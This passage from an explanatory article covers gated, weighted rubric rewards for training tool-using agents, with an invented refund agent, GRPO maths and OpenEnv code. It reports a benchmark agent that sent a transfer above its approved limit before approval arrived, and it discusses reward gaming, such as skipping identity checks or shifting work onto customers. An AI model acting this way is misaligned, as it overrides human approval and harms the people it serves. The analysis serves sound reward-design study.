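# Weighted rubric rewards with hard gates for training multi-step agents

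## What a gated rubric reward is and how an agent learns from it

A gated rubric reward is a scoring method for training an AI agent. It grades several aspects of a finished attempt at a task, multiplies each grade by a weight and adds up the results. The total is void if the agent broke a rule that good work elsewhere must not offset. The agent is a language model that works in steps. It calls a tool, such as a database query or a payment form, reads the result and chooses the next call, until it ends with an answer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task many times, and the scoring method gives each attempt a reward, which is a number. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to act as it did in the attempts with higher rewards.

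A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the agent's steps, tool calls, tool results and final answer. The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible next action, and training changes those probabilities.

### Why rubrics came into use

In mathematics and programming, the reward is easy to compute. A program compares the answer with the known one, or runs the tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it works only where a program can recognise a correct result. For open-ended work, the usual substitute has been a reward model, a second network trained on many human choices between pairs of responses to predict which one people would prefer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper from the data company Scale AI that named the method, objects that reward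 models need many such comparisons and tend to overfit to surface features like length and formatting. Wolfe's overview of the field, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, adds that a single preference label combines all the qualities of a response, so the trainer loses control over which of them count. A rubric lists the qualities as separate statements to check. It can also express a verifiable reward, which Gunjal and colleagues describe as a rubric with one criterion of weight 1. Agents need both kinds of check, often within one task. For example, a program can check the records to see whether a payment went out, but judging whether the message explained the payment clearly requires reading it.

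### The refund agent and its rubric

The example throughout is an invented agent that handles refunds. A customer writes to a shop to ask for a refund. The agent can verify the customer's identity, open the account, read the order, issue a refund, ask a supervisor for approval, write to the customer, or hand the case to a human employee.

A criterion is one checkable statement about a trajectory, scored either pass/fail or on a short scale. A programmatic check can settle "the refund equals the price of the returned item" with a few lines of code that compare the payment log with the order. "The message makes clear when the money will arrive" needs a judge, a second language model that reads the trajectory and decides whether the criterion holds. Wolfe lists several errors that judges make, including a preference for longer texts, a preference for their own output, and poor grading of problems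 they could not solve themselves.

A code check and a judge can also score the same criterion. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tests agents on 50 simulated banking tasks, and in the single-turn half, some criteria have a code check. A criterion fails if its code check fails, whatever the judge's verdict, but the judge can still fail it on meaning when the check passes.

Criteria about the same aspect of the work form a dimension. The refund agent has four dimensions, each with a weight, the number that multiplies its score:

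- outcome, 0.5: the right customer got the right amount;
- procedure, 0.2: the agent took the required steps in the required order;
- message to the customer, 0.2;
- economy of steps, 0.1: no needless or repeated tool calls.

A dimension's score is the average of its criteria scores, so an agent that meets one of two equally important procedure criteria gets 0.5 for procedure. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents to act safely, also uses one set of weights within each dimension and another across dimensions.

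Scoring every criterion separately and then adding the weighted scores is explicit aggregation. With $s_d(\tau)$ for the score of trajectory $\tau$ on dimension $d$, and $w_d$ for that dimension's weight, the sum is

$$S(\tau)=\sum_d w_d\,s_d(\tau),\qquad \sum_d w_d=1.$$

The weights sum to 1 so that scores stay comparable between tasks whose rubrics differ in length. The alternative is implicit aggregation, in which a judge receives the whole rubric and returns one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 10 and rescale the score to lie between 0 and 1. Implicit aggregation saves the designer from tuning numerical weights, but it hides how the judge traded one criterion against another. It is also unreliable for hard rules, because the judge may not follow an instruction to give the lowest score for a certain violation. Multiplying the total by the result of a separate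 check applies the penalty whenever the check finds a violation.

Such a check is a gate: a condition whose failure replaces the weighted total by a fixed low value, the floor, whatever else the agent achieved. The refund agent has two gates. It must verify the customer's identity before it opens the account, and it must not issue a refund above a set limit without approval. Let $g_m(\tau)$ be 1 if gate $m$ holds and 0 if it fails. With a floor of zero the whole reward is

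$$R(\tau)=\Big(\prod_m g_m(\tau)\Big)\sum_d w_d\,s_d(\tau).$$

One failed gate makes the product zero, and the reward with it.

### Four attempts at one refund

Suppose the agent tries the same case four times. In trajectory A, it refunds the right amount but looks things up twice and writes a muddled message. In B, it follows procedure, works quickly and writes an excellent message, but refunds the wrong amount. In C, it does everything well except that it opens the account without checking who is asking. In D, it immediately passes the customer to a human colleague.

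| Trajectory | Outcome (0.5) | Procedure (0.2) | Message (0.2) | Economy (0.1) | Weighted sum | Reward with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clumsy | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B: polished, wrong outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: correct, no identity check | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| D: immediate hand-off | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Without the gate, C scores higher than A despite opening a stranger's account. Skipping the identity check halves C's procedure score, which lowers its reward by 0.1, while A loses 0.15 for a muddled message and some repeated lookups. Even with the gates, D receives 0.4 for doing almost no work, because it opened no account and made no payment and so passes both trivially.

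The problem with C is compensation, where passing easier criteria makes up for failing an important one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives this as the reason for gating its training reward. That reward has the same form as the one above, a weighted sum multiplied by two factors that are each 0 or 1. The first factor is 0 if the response fails one essential criterion outright (a score below 0.5) or meets two or more of them only in part, so the other criteria affect the reward only if the response passes this gate. The second is 0 if the response has faults of form, such as repetition loops or a mixture of languages.

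Bank-World is a close real counterpart of the refund agent, though Rupawalla built it to evaluate agents and did not train any on it. For single-turn tasks, its reward follows the formula above, with a factor of 0 or 1 for the mandatory requirements multiplied by the weighted fraction of criteria passed. The code subtracts 1 for every failed mandatory criterion and replaces any negative result with zero, which gives the same reward because the weighted fraction never exceeds 1. In multi-turn tasks, where a simulated bank employee answers questions and changes instructions, the factor multiplies an average of the fraction of code checks passed and the weighted fraction of rubric criteria passed.

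One of its records shows a gate much like the refund agent's second one. An agent running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon had approval to transfer \$43,650 and then found evidence for a release of \$51,800. It filed a new request, read that the request was still pending, and sent the larger sum a minute and a half later. The manager approved the request three minutes after the transfer. The attempt scored zero. In another attempt, the same model waited for approval before transferring the \$51,800 and got full marks. The early transfer also failed three rubric criteria with a combined weight of 0.27, so without the gate the attempt could have scored as much as 0.73 on the rubric half of its score. Across the nine tasks that Rupawalla audited for this fault, 41 attempts broke the approval rule, and all of them scored zero.

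Bank-World's rubrics gate much more than the refund agent's. Every single-turn task gates both the main decision and the required actions, so B and D would also score zero there. Of 800 single-turn attempts, 399 scored zero, 339 got full marks and only 62 fell in between.

### From rewards to a changed policy

A reward of 0.85 means little by itself. It may be a triumph on a hard case or below par on an easy one, and the training algorithm needs something to compare it with. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of about the policy's own size to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped that network and introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. One round goes like this:

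1. The current policy makes a group of $G$ attempts at the task. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question, Gunjal and colleagues 16.
2. The reward function scores each one, which gives $r_1,\dots,r_G$.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into a group-relative advantage.
4. It adjusts the policy so that the actions in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage less so.

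The advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean $\mu$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around that mean:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}.$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the advantage measures only an attempt's value relative to other attempts at the same prompt. If all attempts earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The denominator is also zero, so *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the policy-update half of such algorithms, includes a small positive constant in the formula to prevent division by zero.

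For the four refund attempts the numbers are as follows.

| Trajectory | Reward, no gates | Advantage | Reward, gates | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | +0.87 | 0.85 | +1.36 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.5 | +0.21 |
| C | 0.9 | +1.10 | 0 | −1.44 |
| D | 0.4 | −1.21 | 0.4 | −0.12 |

Take C without gates. The group's mean is 0.6625 and its standard deviation 0.216, so C's advantage is (0.9 − 0.6625) / 0.216, or about 1.10. This is the largest in the group: the update pushes the policy hardest towards the attempt that skipped the identity check. With the gates in place the mean falls to 0.4375, the standard deviation rises to 0.303, and C becomes the attempt that the update pushes away from hardest. (These figures divide the summed squares by four when computing the standard deviation. Some software divides by three, which would turn C's +1.10 into +0.95. *OR Else* notes that the estimate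 depends on this convention.)

As a side effect, a gate that fires on one trajectory changes the advantage of every other trajectory in its group. B refunded the wrong amount, and its reward is 0.5 in both columns, but its advantage goes from clearly negative to slightly positive because C's zero lowers the group mean below 0.5. This happens partly because the group is so small. A second attempt as good as A would raise the mean to 0.52, and B's reward would then be just below it.

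What the algorithm does with the advantages is the fourth step. A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text, and an action such as a tool call is a run of tokens. Let $o_i$ be the text of attempt $i$ and $|o_i|$ its length in tokens. For the token at position $t$, let $\rho_{i,t}$ be its probability under the adjusted policy divided by its probability under the policy that made the attempt. GRPO then adjusts the policy to maximise

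$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right].$$

Raising a token's probability raises $J$ if $A_i$ is positive and lowers it if $A_i$ is negative. The clip function limits the ratio to a narrow band around 1, so a token adds nothing more to $J$ once its probability has moved far enough in the favoured direction. This keeps one lucky or unlucky group from changing the policy too much. DeepSeekMath's version also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to solve mathematical problems with tools, omits the penalty but otherwise uses the same objective, with one reward for each whole trajectory.

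The same $A_i$ multiplies every token of the attempt. In the gated case, the courteous message at the end of C gets −1.44, and so does the step that opens the account without an identity check. Training can separate the faulty step from the others only over many groups. Courteous messages also appear in attempts that pass the gate, so the updates to them partly cancel, while an attempt that opens an account without an identity check always receives the floor reward.

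### The same reward in code

OpenEnv, a software library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, has ready-made parts for this structure. An environment in OpenEnv is the simulated workplace in which the agent acts. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, each step returns what the agent can now see, a reward, and a flag that marks the end of the attempt. The reward comes from objects of a class called `Rubric`. The word is narrower there, since a single check already counts as a `Rubric`, and containers combine several into one. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, the tutorial for this part of the library, builds a reward for a coding agent: code that does not compile gets zero, code that passes fewer than half of its tests gets zero, and anything else gets 0.7 times the fraction of tests passed plus 0.3 times a style score. The refund agent's reward has the same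 shape (the names of the individual checks are invented):

```python
reward = Sequential(
    Gate(IdentityVerifiedFirst()),
    Gate(RefundWithinAuthority()),
    WeightedSum(
        [Outcome(), Procedure(), CustomerMessage(), Economy()],
        weights=[0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1],
    ),
)
```

`WeightedSum` computes the sum in the formula and raises an error unless the weights add up to 1. `Gate` returns zero if the check inside it scores below a threshold, and otherwise returns that check's score. The default threshold is 1.0, a complete pass. `Sequential` runs its parts in order and returns zero as soon as one of them does. Stopping early also saves money, because `Sequential` never calls a judge model placed after a failed gate.

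`Sequential` returns the score of the last part it ran instead of multiplying the scores, according to Hugging Face's source code for the containers. With pass-or-fail gates first and the weighted sum last, that score equals the product in the formula. If the sum comes first and a gate last, every attempt that earns any credit and passes the gate gets 1.0, so the weights have no effect.

The snippet assumes that each check can read the finished record from the final observation. Where the environment keeps no such log, a class called `TrajectoryRubric` collects the steps, returns 0.0 after each of them, and scores the whole record when the attempt ends. It combines badly with `Sequential`, which treats that interim 0.0 as a failure and stops. A second `TrajectoryRubric` further down the line would then see only the last step of the attempt, as one can work out from Hugging Face's code for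 the class. The safe course is to write gates and sum into one scoring function:

```python
class RefundReward(TrajectoryRubric):
    def score_trajectory(self, trajectory):
        if not identity_verified_first(trajectory):
            return 0.0
        if not refund_within_authority(trajectory):
            return 0.0
        return (0.5 * outcome(trajectory)
                + 0.2 * procedure(trajectory)
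                + 0.2 * message(trajectory)
                + 0.1 * economy(trajectory))

    def compute_step_rewards(self):
        final = self.score_trajectory(self._trajectory)
        return [final] * len(self._trajectory)
```

The second method, which the class requires, uses the final score to assign a reward to each step. Here each step gets the full score, much as GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. A ready-made variant discounts earlier steps, so later steps receive more. For training, the tutorial recommends passing the reward to the GRPO trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's library for reinforcement learning on language models. The trainer receives one number per attempt. The scores of the separate parts are available for logging, but the optimiser doesn't use them.

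## Choosing the dimensions and setting their weights

Designing the refund agent's rubric requires choosing which qualities to score and how much weight to give each. The choice of qualities comes first because adjusting the weights cannot make up for a quality that the rubric leaves out.

### Outcome and process

An outcome criterion concerns what an attempt achieved, and a process criterion concerns how the agent went about it. The shop cares most about outcomes, but a reward based only on outcomes gives little information about failed attempts. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compare two attempts by a coding agent. In one, the agent reproduces the bug and finds the module responsible but does not finish. In the other, it browses unrelated files. A reward for passing the tests gives both zero, while process criteria can score them differently.

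The drawback is that process criteria also reward work that achieves nothing. Trajectory D, the immediate hand-off, got half of its 0.4 for procedure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) works through an extreme case, with an agent that collects rewards as it moves between states. The designer wants it to reach a terminal goal. The faulty reward function gives a large reward $M$ there, but also a small reward at an instrumental goal, a state that is useful only as a step on the way. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal can get an average reward of $M/20$. Moving on to the terminal goal brings the large reward but then commits the agent to a very long stay in a common state. This lowers its average, so the policy with the highest average reward never leaves the instrumental goal.

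That result depends on an agent that can collect the same small reward repeatedly. The refund agent is scored once per attempt, so procedure never adds more than 0.2 to its reward. A rubric that gave 0.05 for every fact the agent verified would bring the problem back, because the agent could keep verifying facts instead of paying the refund.

A useful test for a process criterion is whether the shop would still object to a skipped step if the refund was correct. It would object to a skipped identity check, but not to an agent that got the amount right without reading the returns policy. Reading the policy matters only because it helps the agent get the amount right, which the outcome dimension already rewards. Scoring the reading as well rewards success twice and gives some reward for failure. This can still be useful while correct refunds are rare, because it gives the training algorithm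 something to learn from, but a small weight is enough.

### Overlapping and minor criteria

Criteria of the same kind can also reward the same thing more than once. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from rubrics that weight every criterion equally. In one, an answer that names the wrong capital of France outscores the correct answer because it has a heading and a friendly closing. In the other, three criteria describe the same recommendation, so an answer that makes it outscores a more informative one that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours.

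A flat list of criteria makes it easy to give minor qualities too much weight. Suppose the refund rubric had one criterion for the right amount and four for greeting, thanks, tone and sign-off, each worth 0.2. A courteous message about a wrong refund would score 0.8, and a curt message about a correct one would score 0.2. Grouping the criteria into dimensions prevents this. The four courtesy criteria then share the message dimension's weight of 0.2, and adding a fifth reduces the weight of each without changing their total.

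Grouping criteria does not prevent double counting, though. If three of the four message criteria check, in different words, whether the message states the amount, then stating the amount is worth 0.15 and everything else about the message is worth 0.05. Overlap between dimensions is harder to notice. For example, if the procedure criteria include "no step repeated", a repeated lookup may lower the score under both economy and procedure.

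Overlapping criteria tend to pass and fail together, so one can look for them by scoring a sample of trajectories. A method that lowers the weight of such correlated criteria was the strongest rival in Yang and colleagues' comparison of weighting methods. But two criteria can be correlated without describing the same quality, because the current policy may get both right on easy cases and both wrong on hard ones. Only reading the criteria can show whether they really overlap.

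### Qualities left out

No rubric covers everything that matters, and training on a rubric can make the qualities it leaves out worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a simple model to show why this can happen.

In the model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes that a person values, and the person's utility rises with each. A constraint represents limited resources, so beyond some point improving one attribute means giving up some of another. The robot's objective rises with some of the attributes and omits the others. If the robot settled on a state where an omitted attribute was above its minimum, it could still raise the objective by lowering that attribute a little and spending the freed resources on an included one. So if the robot settles anywhere, it settles where every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

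In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may not add up to more than 100. The designers score only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts at 1 for each of these and 7 for each of the other two, so utility is 16. As it shifts resources to the scored pair, it may reach 5 for all four, where utility is at its maximum of 20. The scored objective keeps rising past that point until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start, though an evaluation of utility halfway through would have found an improvement.

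An ignored attribute may reach its minimum without harm if that minimum is tolerable. The main theorem adds two conditions under which the person's welfare ends up below any given level. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns or rising costs. Second, at least one ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough to cause such a loss.

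The refund agent's rubric has such a gap. Its economy dimension counts tool calls but not questions to the customer, so an agent scores higher if it asks the customer for the order number, date and price instead of making three lookups. This leaves the customer with more work. The theorem applies only in part, because it assumes that the objective always rises with the scored attributes and that the robot pursues it to the limit. A pass-or-fail criterion adds no further reward once the agent passes it, and training runs end. The argument also doesn't apply where the omitted quality doesn't compete with a scored one for steps, words or attention. But once the agent has learned to replace lookups with questions to the customer, nothing in the reward corrects this.

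Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to make the robot leave the ignored attributes unchanged, which is hard when nobody has listed them. The other is to revise the objective as the world changes. To guide these revisions, they define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small improvement, divided by the resources it uses. If the objective covers the most sensitive attributes and the robot wastes nothing, small gains in the objective also increase utility. As the scored attributes improve, their sensitivity usually falls, and eventually others should replace them. For a rubric, this means choosing dimensions by what the current policy lacks and reading new trajectories during training to see what has become worse.

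Economists reached a related result about paying people. In the model of Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Their main example is teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in favour of the basic skills on the test. When risk plays no part, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

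$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The fraction comes from the worker's cost of effort and equals the effort lost on the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one. The employer should therefore pay the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. If effort on one task makes the other easier, the fraction is negative and the rate should go up.

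In an extreme case, a home-repair job is worthless without the contractor's courtesy and attention to detail, and neither can be measured. Any bonus for finishing on time would draw all the contractor's effort to speed, so the best contract is a fixed wage, even though the finishing date is easy to measure.

The reasoning about wages also applies to reward weights. Any care the model brings from earlier training corresponds to the worker's unpaid goodwill, and leaving a dimension out of the reward corresponds to paying a fixed wage. A shop that cannot measure how well the agent treats upset customers should therefore give speed less weight than it would deserve on its own, and perhaps none. Holmstrom and Milgrom also observe that employers often restrict what workers may do when they cannot measure the work well. The shop could similarly make the hand-off tool available only after the agent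 has opened the order, instead of looking for a weight that discourages needless hand-offs.

### A weight is an exchange rate

The weights in a sum determine how much of one score the agent can trade for another, though people often read them as statements of importance. With weights of 0.5 for outcome and 0.1 for economy, an agent that gives up 0.1 of outcome score to gain 0.5 of economy score receives the same total reward. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on what those fractions mean in practice, so a designer should check the weights against pairs of whole trajectories.

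Trajectories A and C are such a pair. A scored 0.5 for message and for economy, C scored 0.5 for procedure because of the skipped identity check, and both scored 1 for everything else. Writing $w_p$, $w_m$ and $w_e$ for the weights of procedure, message and economy, the difference between their ungated scores is

$$S(C)-S(A)=0.5\,(w_m+w_e-w_p).$$

C scores higher than A as long as the procedure weight is less than the sum of the message and economy weights. In the refund rubric, that sum is 0.3 and the procedure weight is 0.2, so C leads by 0.05. If the designer raises the procedure weight $w_p$ and shrinks the other three in proportion, the two trajectories tie when $w_p=0.375\,(1-w_p)$, or $w_p \approx 0.27$.

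A weight of 0.28 would put A ahead of C, but it would not ensure that attempts that pass the identity check always outscore attempts that skip it. The check is only half of the procedure dimension, so no procedure weight can put an attempt that passes the check and fails everything else ahead of one that skips the check and does everything else perfectly. That would require making the check its own dimension, with more than half of the total weight.

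That also narrows the gap between attempts that pass the check. If the check gets a weight of 0.52 and the four dimensions share the remaining 0.48 in their old proportions, C drops to 0.48 and comes last, as it should. But B, which refunded the wrong amount, rises to 0.76 because it passed the check. A scores 0.93, so its lead over B shrinks from 0.35 to 0.17. Most of the reward now comes from passing a check that every careful attempt passes anyway.

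If pass-or-fail criteria have a strict order of importance, so that passing one always counts for more than passing all the less important ones, each weight must exceed the sum of those below it. The smallest whole numbers that satisfy this are the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). With ten criteria, the last receives 1/1023 of the total weight, which is too little for the agent to learn anything from it. A weighted sum therefore suits qualities that the designer is willing to trade off against each other, and it can include only a few that must not be traded off.

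The effect of the weights also depends on how hard each score is to raise. Suppose that in one case out of ten the records hide an earlier partial refund, and finding it takes six extra lookups. An agent that always checks raises its chance of paying the right amount by 0.1, which adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to its average reward. If each extra lookup lowers the economy score by 0.1, the six lookups subtract 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The agent therefore gets a higher average reward by not checking, even though outcome has five times the weight of economy.

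Criteria with equal weights pay the same for passing, whatever the effort. Imagine that a friendly sign-off and the correct handling of a split payment have the same weight. The untrained policy writes the sign-off in half of its attempts and handles the split payment correctly in one attempt out of a hundred. In a group of 16 attempts, the chance that even one gets the split payment right is about 15 per cent. The other groups contain nothing to reinforce, while nearly every group contains some attempts with the sign-off and some without. The policy learns the sign-off first. (How hard a weight pulls on the policy depends in general on how much the scores vary within a group.)

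If the two criteria compete for the same steps or words, the easy one keeps its advantage afterwards. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker who can move effort freely between tasks divides it only if a little more effort earns the same in each. Otherwise the worker puts all of it into the task that pays better. Raising the weight of the hard criterion corrects the imbalance in reward, but it helps only once the policy meets that criterion at least occasionally.

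### A balance that no weights can select

Some goals cannot be achieved with any choice of weights. Suppose training could produce one of three policies, each with a thoroughness score and a speed score that do not vary between attempts. Let $w$ be the weight on thoroughness and $1-w$ the weight on speed.

| Policy | Thoroughness | Speed | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.2 | $0.2+0.7w$ |
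| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.5$ |
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.9 | $0.9-0.7w$ |

The balanced policy beats the thorough one only if $w$ is below 3/7 (about 0.43) and beats the fast one only if $w$ is above 4/7 (about 0.57), so no weight makes it the best of the three. The fast policy wins when $w$ is below 0.5, and the thorough one wins when $w$ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the two tie at 0.55, with the balanced policy behind them. A designer who gradually raises the weight from 0.45 to 0.55 in search of a compromise will instead see the winner switch abruptly from the fast policy to the thorough one at 0.5.

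We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with thoroughness on one axis and speed on the other. All points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the score means pushing that line outwards until it touches the last available point. The balanced policy lies below the line joining the two extremes, so whatever the weights, the moving line passes it before reaching at least one of the extremes. If the balanced policy scored 0.6 on both, it would lie above the joining line, and any weight between 3/7 and 4/7 would select it. The limit therefore applies when a compromise does both jobs poorly, which is common when each job requires full commitment.

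An agent that picks one of the two extremes at random, with equal chances, averages 0.55 on both qualities and so beats the balanced policy on both. This is a reason to prefer the mixture for qualities where only the average matters, such as the total time that the agent takes over a month. But if each customer needs a reasonable measure of both qualities, the mixture fails all of them, because half get thorough but slow service and the other half get fast but careless service.

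A weighted sum cannot express a need for both qualities in the same attempt, because its average over attempts depends only on the average of each score. Multiplying the two scores within each attempt rewards having both. The balanced policy then gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 every time, while each extreme gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, as does any mixture of the extremes. Taking the lower of the two scores also favors the balanced policy, by 0.5 to 0.2. Both methods make the value of one quality depend on the presence of the other.

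### Weights from categories

The simplest way to set weights is to sort the criteria into a few levels of importance and give each level a fixed weight. This requires only a person or model that can tell the levels apart. Gunjal and colleagues used four labels: Essential (1.0), Important (0.7), Optional (0.3) and Pitfall (0.9). A Pitfall criterion covers a typical error but is worded positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns credit by avoiding the error. A strong language model, given the reference answer, wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question and assigned the labels.

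One rubric from their medical data shows where this weighting fails. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The rubric has two Essential criteria (the right formula and the right dose), three Important ones, one Optional one and one Pitfall, and the weights add up to 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the correct dose still scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, because the Essential label increases the penalty for an error but doesn't prevent a high score. An answer that meets only the two Essential criteria scores 0.38.

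Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions, and compared four rewards. In the first, a judge scored the answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The second used the same generic rubric for every question. The other two used a rubric written for each question, one with explicit aggregation and the other with implicit aggregation. On HealthBench, a test with grading criteria written by physicians, training with the implicit version gave scores up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than training without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7 per cent. The generic rubric did worse than the question-specific ones because it missed what each question required.

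The implicit version also did better overall than explicit weights, which Gunjal and colleagues describe as easier to control but brittle. This is evidence against setting weights by hand, at least for single answers to medical and scientific questions. It is less relevant to the refund agent, whose designer has to know how much a skipped step lowers the reward. Gunjal and colleagues did not test agents, and they leave tool use to later work.

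Their smaller experiments suggest that the choice of criteria matters more than the labels. They trained further models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. The model trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2 per cent. Keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9, removing the labels raised it to 38.8, and removing the Pitfalls did not change it. Each figure is a single score without a margin of error, so the small rise proves little, but the labels brought no visible benefit. In another comparison, rubrics that a model wrote with access to the reference answers led to a score of 35.9 per cent, rubrics by human experts to 34.8, and rubrics that a model wrote without the answers to 32.0.

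The rubrics also compensated for weak judges. In a separate test, judges of different sizes all scored a good medical answer above a deliberately damaged copy more often when they had the rubric, and the smallest judge improved most. Across judges, models trained with rubrics also scored higher, between 0.250 and 0.279, compared with 0.220 to 0.254 for those trained without them.

### Weights from experts and from ranked examples

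An expert in the task can also set the weights directly. But experts tend to rate how important each dimension is, and a rating of eight out of ten for clear messages doesn't specify how much of another dimension to give up for them. It works better to ask experts to choose between whole attempts, such as A and C. If they prefer A, the procedure weight must exceed the sum of the message and economy weights. Each choice adds one inequality, and with enough of them a program can find weights that satisfy them all or come as close as possible.

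OpenAI used this idea before rubric rewards had their name. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, trained a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely and to answer harmless ones. They split the desired behaviour into propositions, such as "contains a short apology" or "judges the user", and a grader model estimated the probability $\phi_i$ that each was true. The reward for a completion $c$ to a prompt $p$ was

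$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c),$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score of an ordinary reward model trained for helpfulness. To find the weights, they had a model write several completions per prompt with known faults: a perfect refusal, two with bad traits such as a judgmental tone, and one that complied with the dangerous request. The written policy fixed their order. The fitting procedure then penalised every pair in which the better completion did not outscore the worse one by a set margin. Because the total has to respect the order, the weights come out large enough to overrule the helpfulness model where it prefers an unsafe answer.

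The researchers labelled only 518 completions by hand to tune the grader's instructions. A capable grader mattered more. The smallest model they tried judged 44 per cent of the propositions correctly, and the largest judged 94 per cent. On a measure that combines safety and usefulness, the trained model scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety feedback. That result is for the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the fitted weights contributed.

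Fitting also reveals rankings that no positive weights can produce. A shop may prefer D, the immediate hand-off, to B, which paid out the wrong amount. But B scores at least as high as D on all four dimensions and higher on one, so D can't have the higher total if the weights are positive. A failed fit is an easy way to discover that the rubric lacks a criterion, perhaps "made no wrong payment". Mu and colleagues enabled their weighted sum to represent more rankings by adding features for whole classes of behaviour. The feature "ideal", for instance, multiplies the probabilities of all the propositions that an ideal answer must satisfy, so it is high only if every one of them is likely to be true. Fitting still can't account for faults that are missing from the examples. If no example has the agent questioning the customer at length, the fitted weights carry no information about that fault.

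### Weights from task outcomes

When a program can check the final result, past attempts can replace human rankings. Yao and colleagues wanted to score coding agents after 40 steps, long before the tests could run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol compared earlier attempts with known test results to write a rubric for each task, then proposed weights. It tended to overweight secondary behaviour and underweight the task's central difficulty, so the researchers kept the criteria and searched for the weights that most often gave the more successful of two attempts the higher score.

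The search changes one weight at a time, keeps changes that improve agreement with the test results, and then tries swapping criteria in and out, with at most six in use. To avoid fitting the judge's random errors, it averages over 200 altered copies of the scores, in which each five-level score has a 10 per cent chance of moving down a level and the same chance of moving up. The fitted weights ordered 72.88 per cent of 3,410 held-out pairs correctly, compared with 66.41 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol's proposed weights.

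That comparison overstates how well the fitted weights work, because the held-out pairs recombine the attempts used for fitting. On new attempts produced by the policy during training, the rubric and the tests agreed on 60.9 per cent of 21,938 pairs, with ties counted as errors. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. Even so, a small model trained on these scores solved 51.6 per cent of the test tasks, compared with 49.7 per cent for a model trained on full attempts and real test results. The two runs differ in many ways besides the weights, and the margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

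The method needs many finished attempts, a reliable way to check success, and criteria that matter only because they lead to success. It could do harm if used for the refund agent. Skipping the identity check does not make the refund less accurate and may leave the agent more steps to get the amount right, so a search that rewards agreement with correct refunds would give the identity check a weight of zero.

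### Weights from pairwise comparisons of importance

The method of Yang and colleagues needs neither ranked attempts nor outcomes. A language model compares the criteria two at a time and decides which is more important for the task. It sees each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two answers agree. The results go into a table with one row and one column per criterion. The entry $a_{ij}$ is a fixed number $\alpha$ if criterion $i$ is more important than criterion $j$, $1/\alpha$ if it is less important, and 1 if neither is. Ideally every entry would equal the ratio of the two weights, $w_i/w_j$. When no set of weights can achieve that exactly, the method takes the principal eigenvector of the table, the positive solution of

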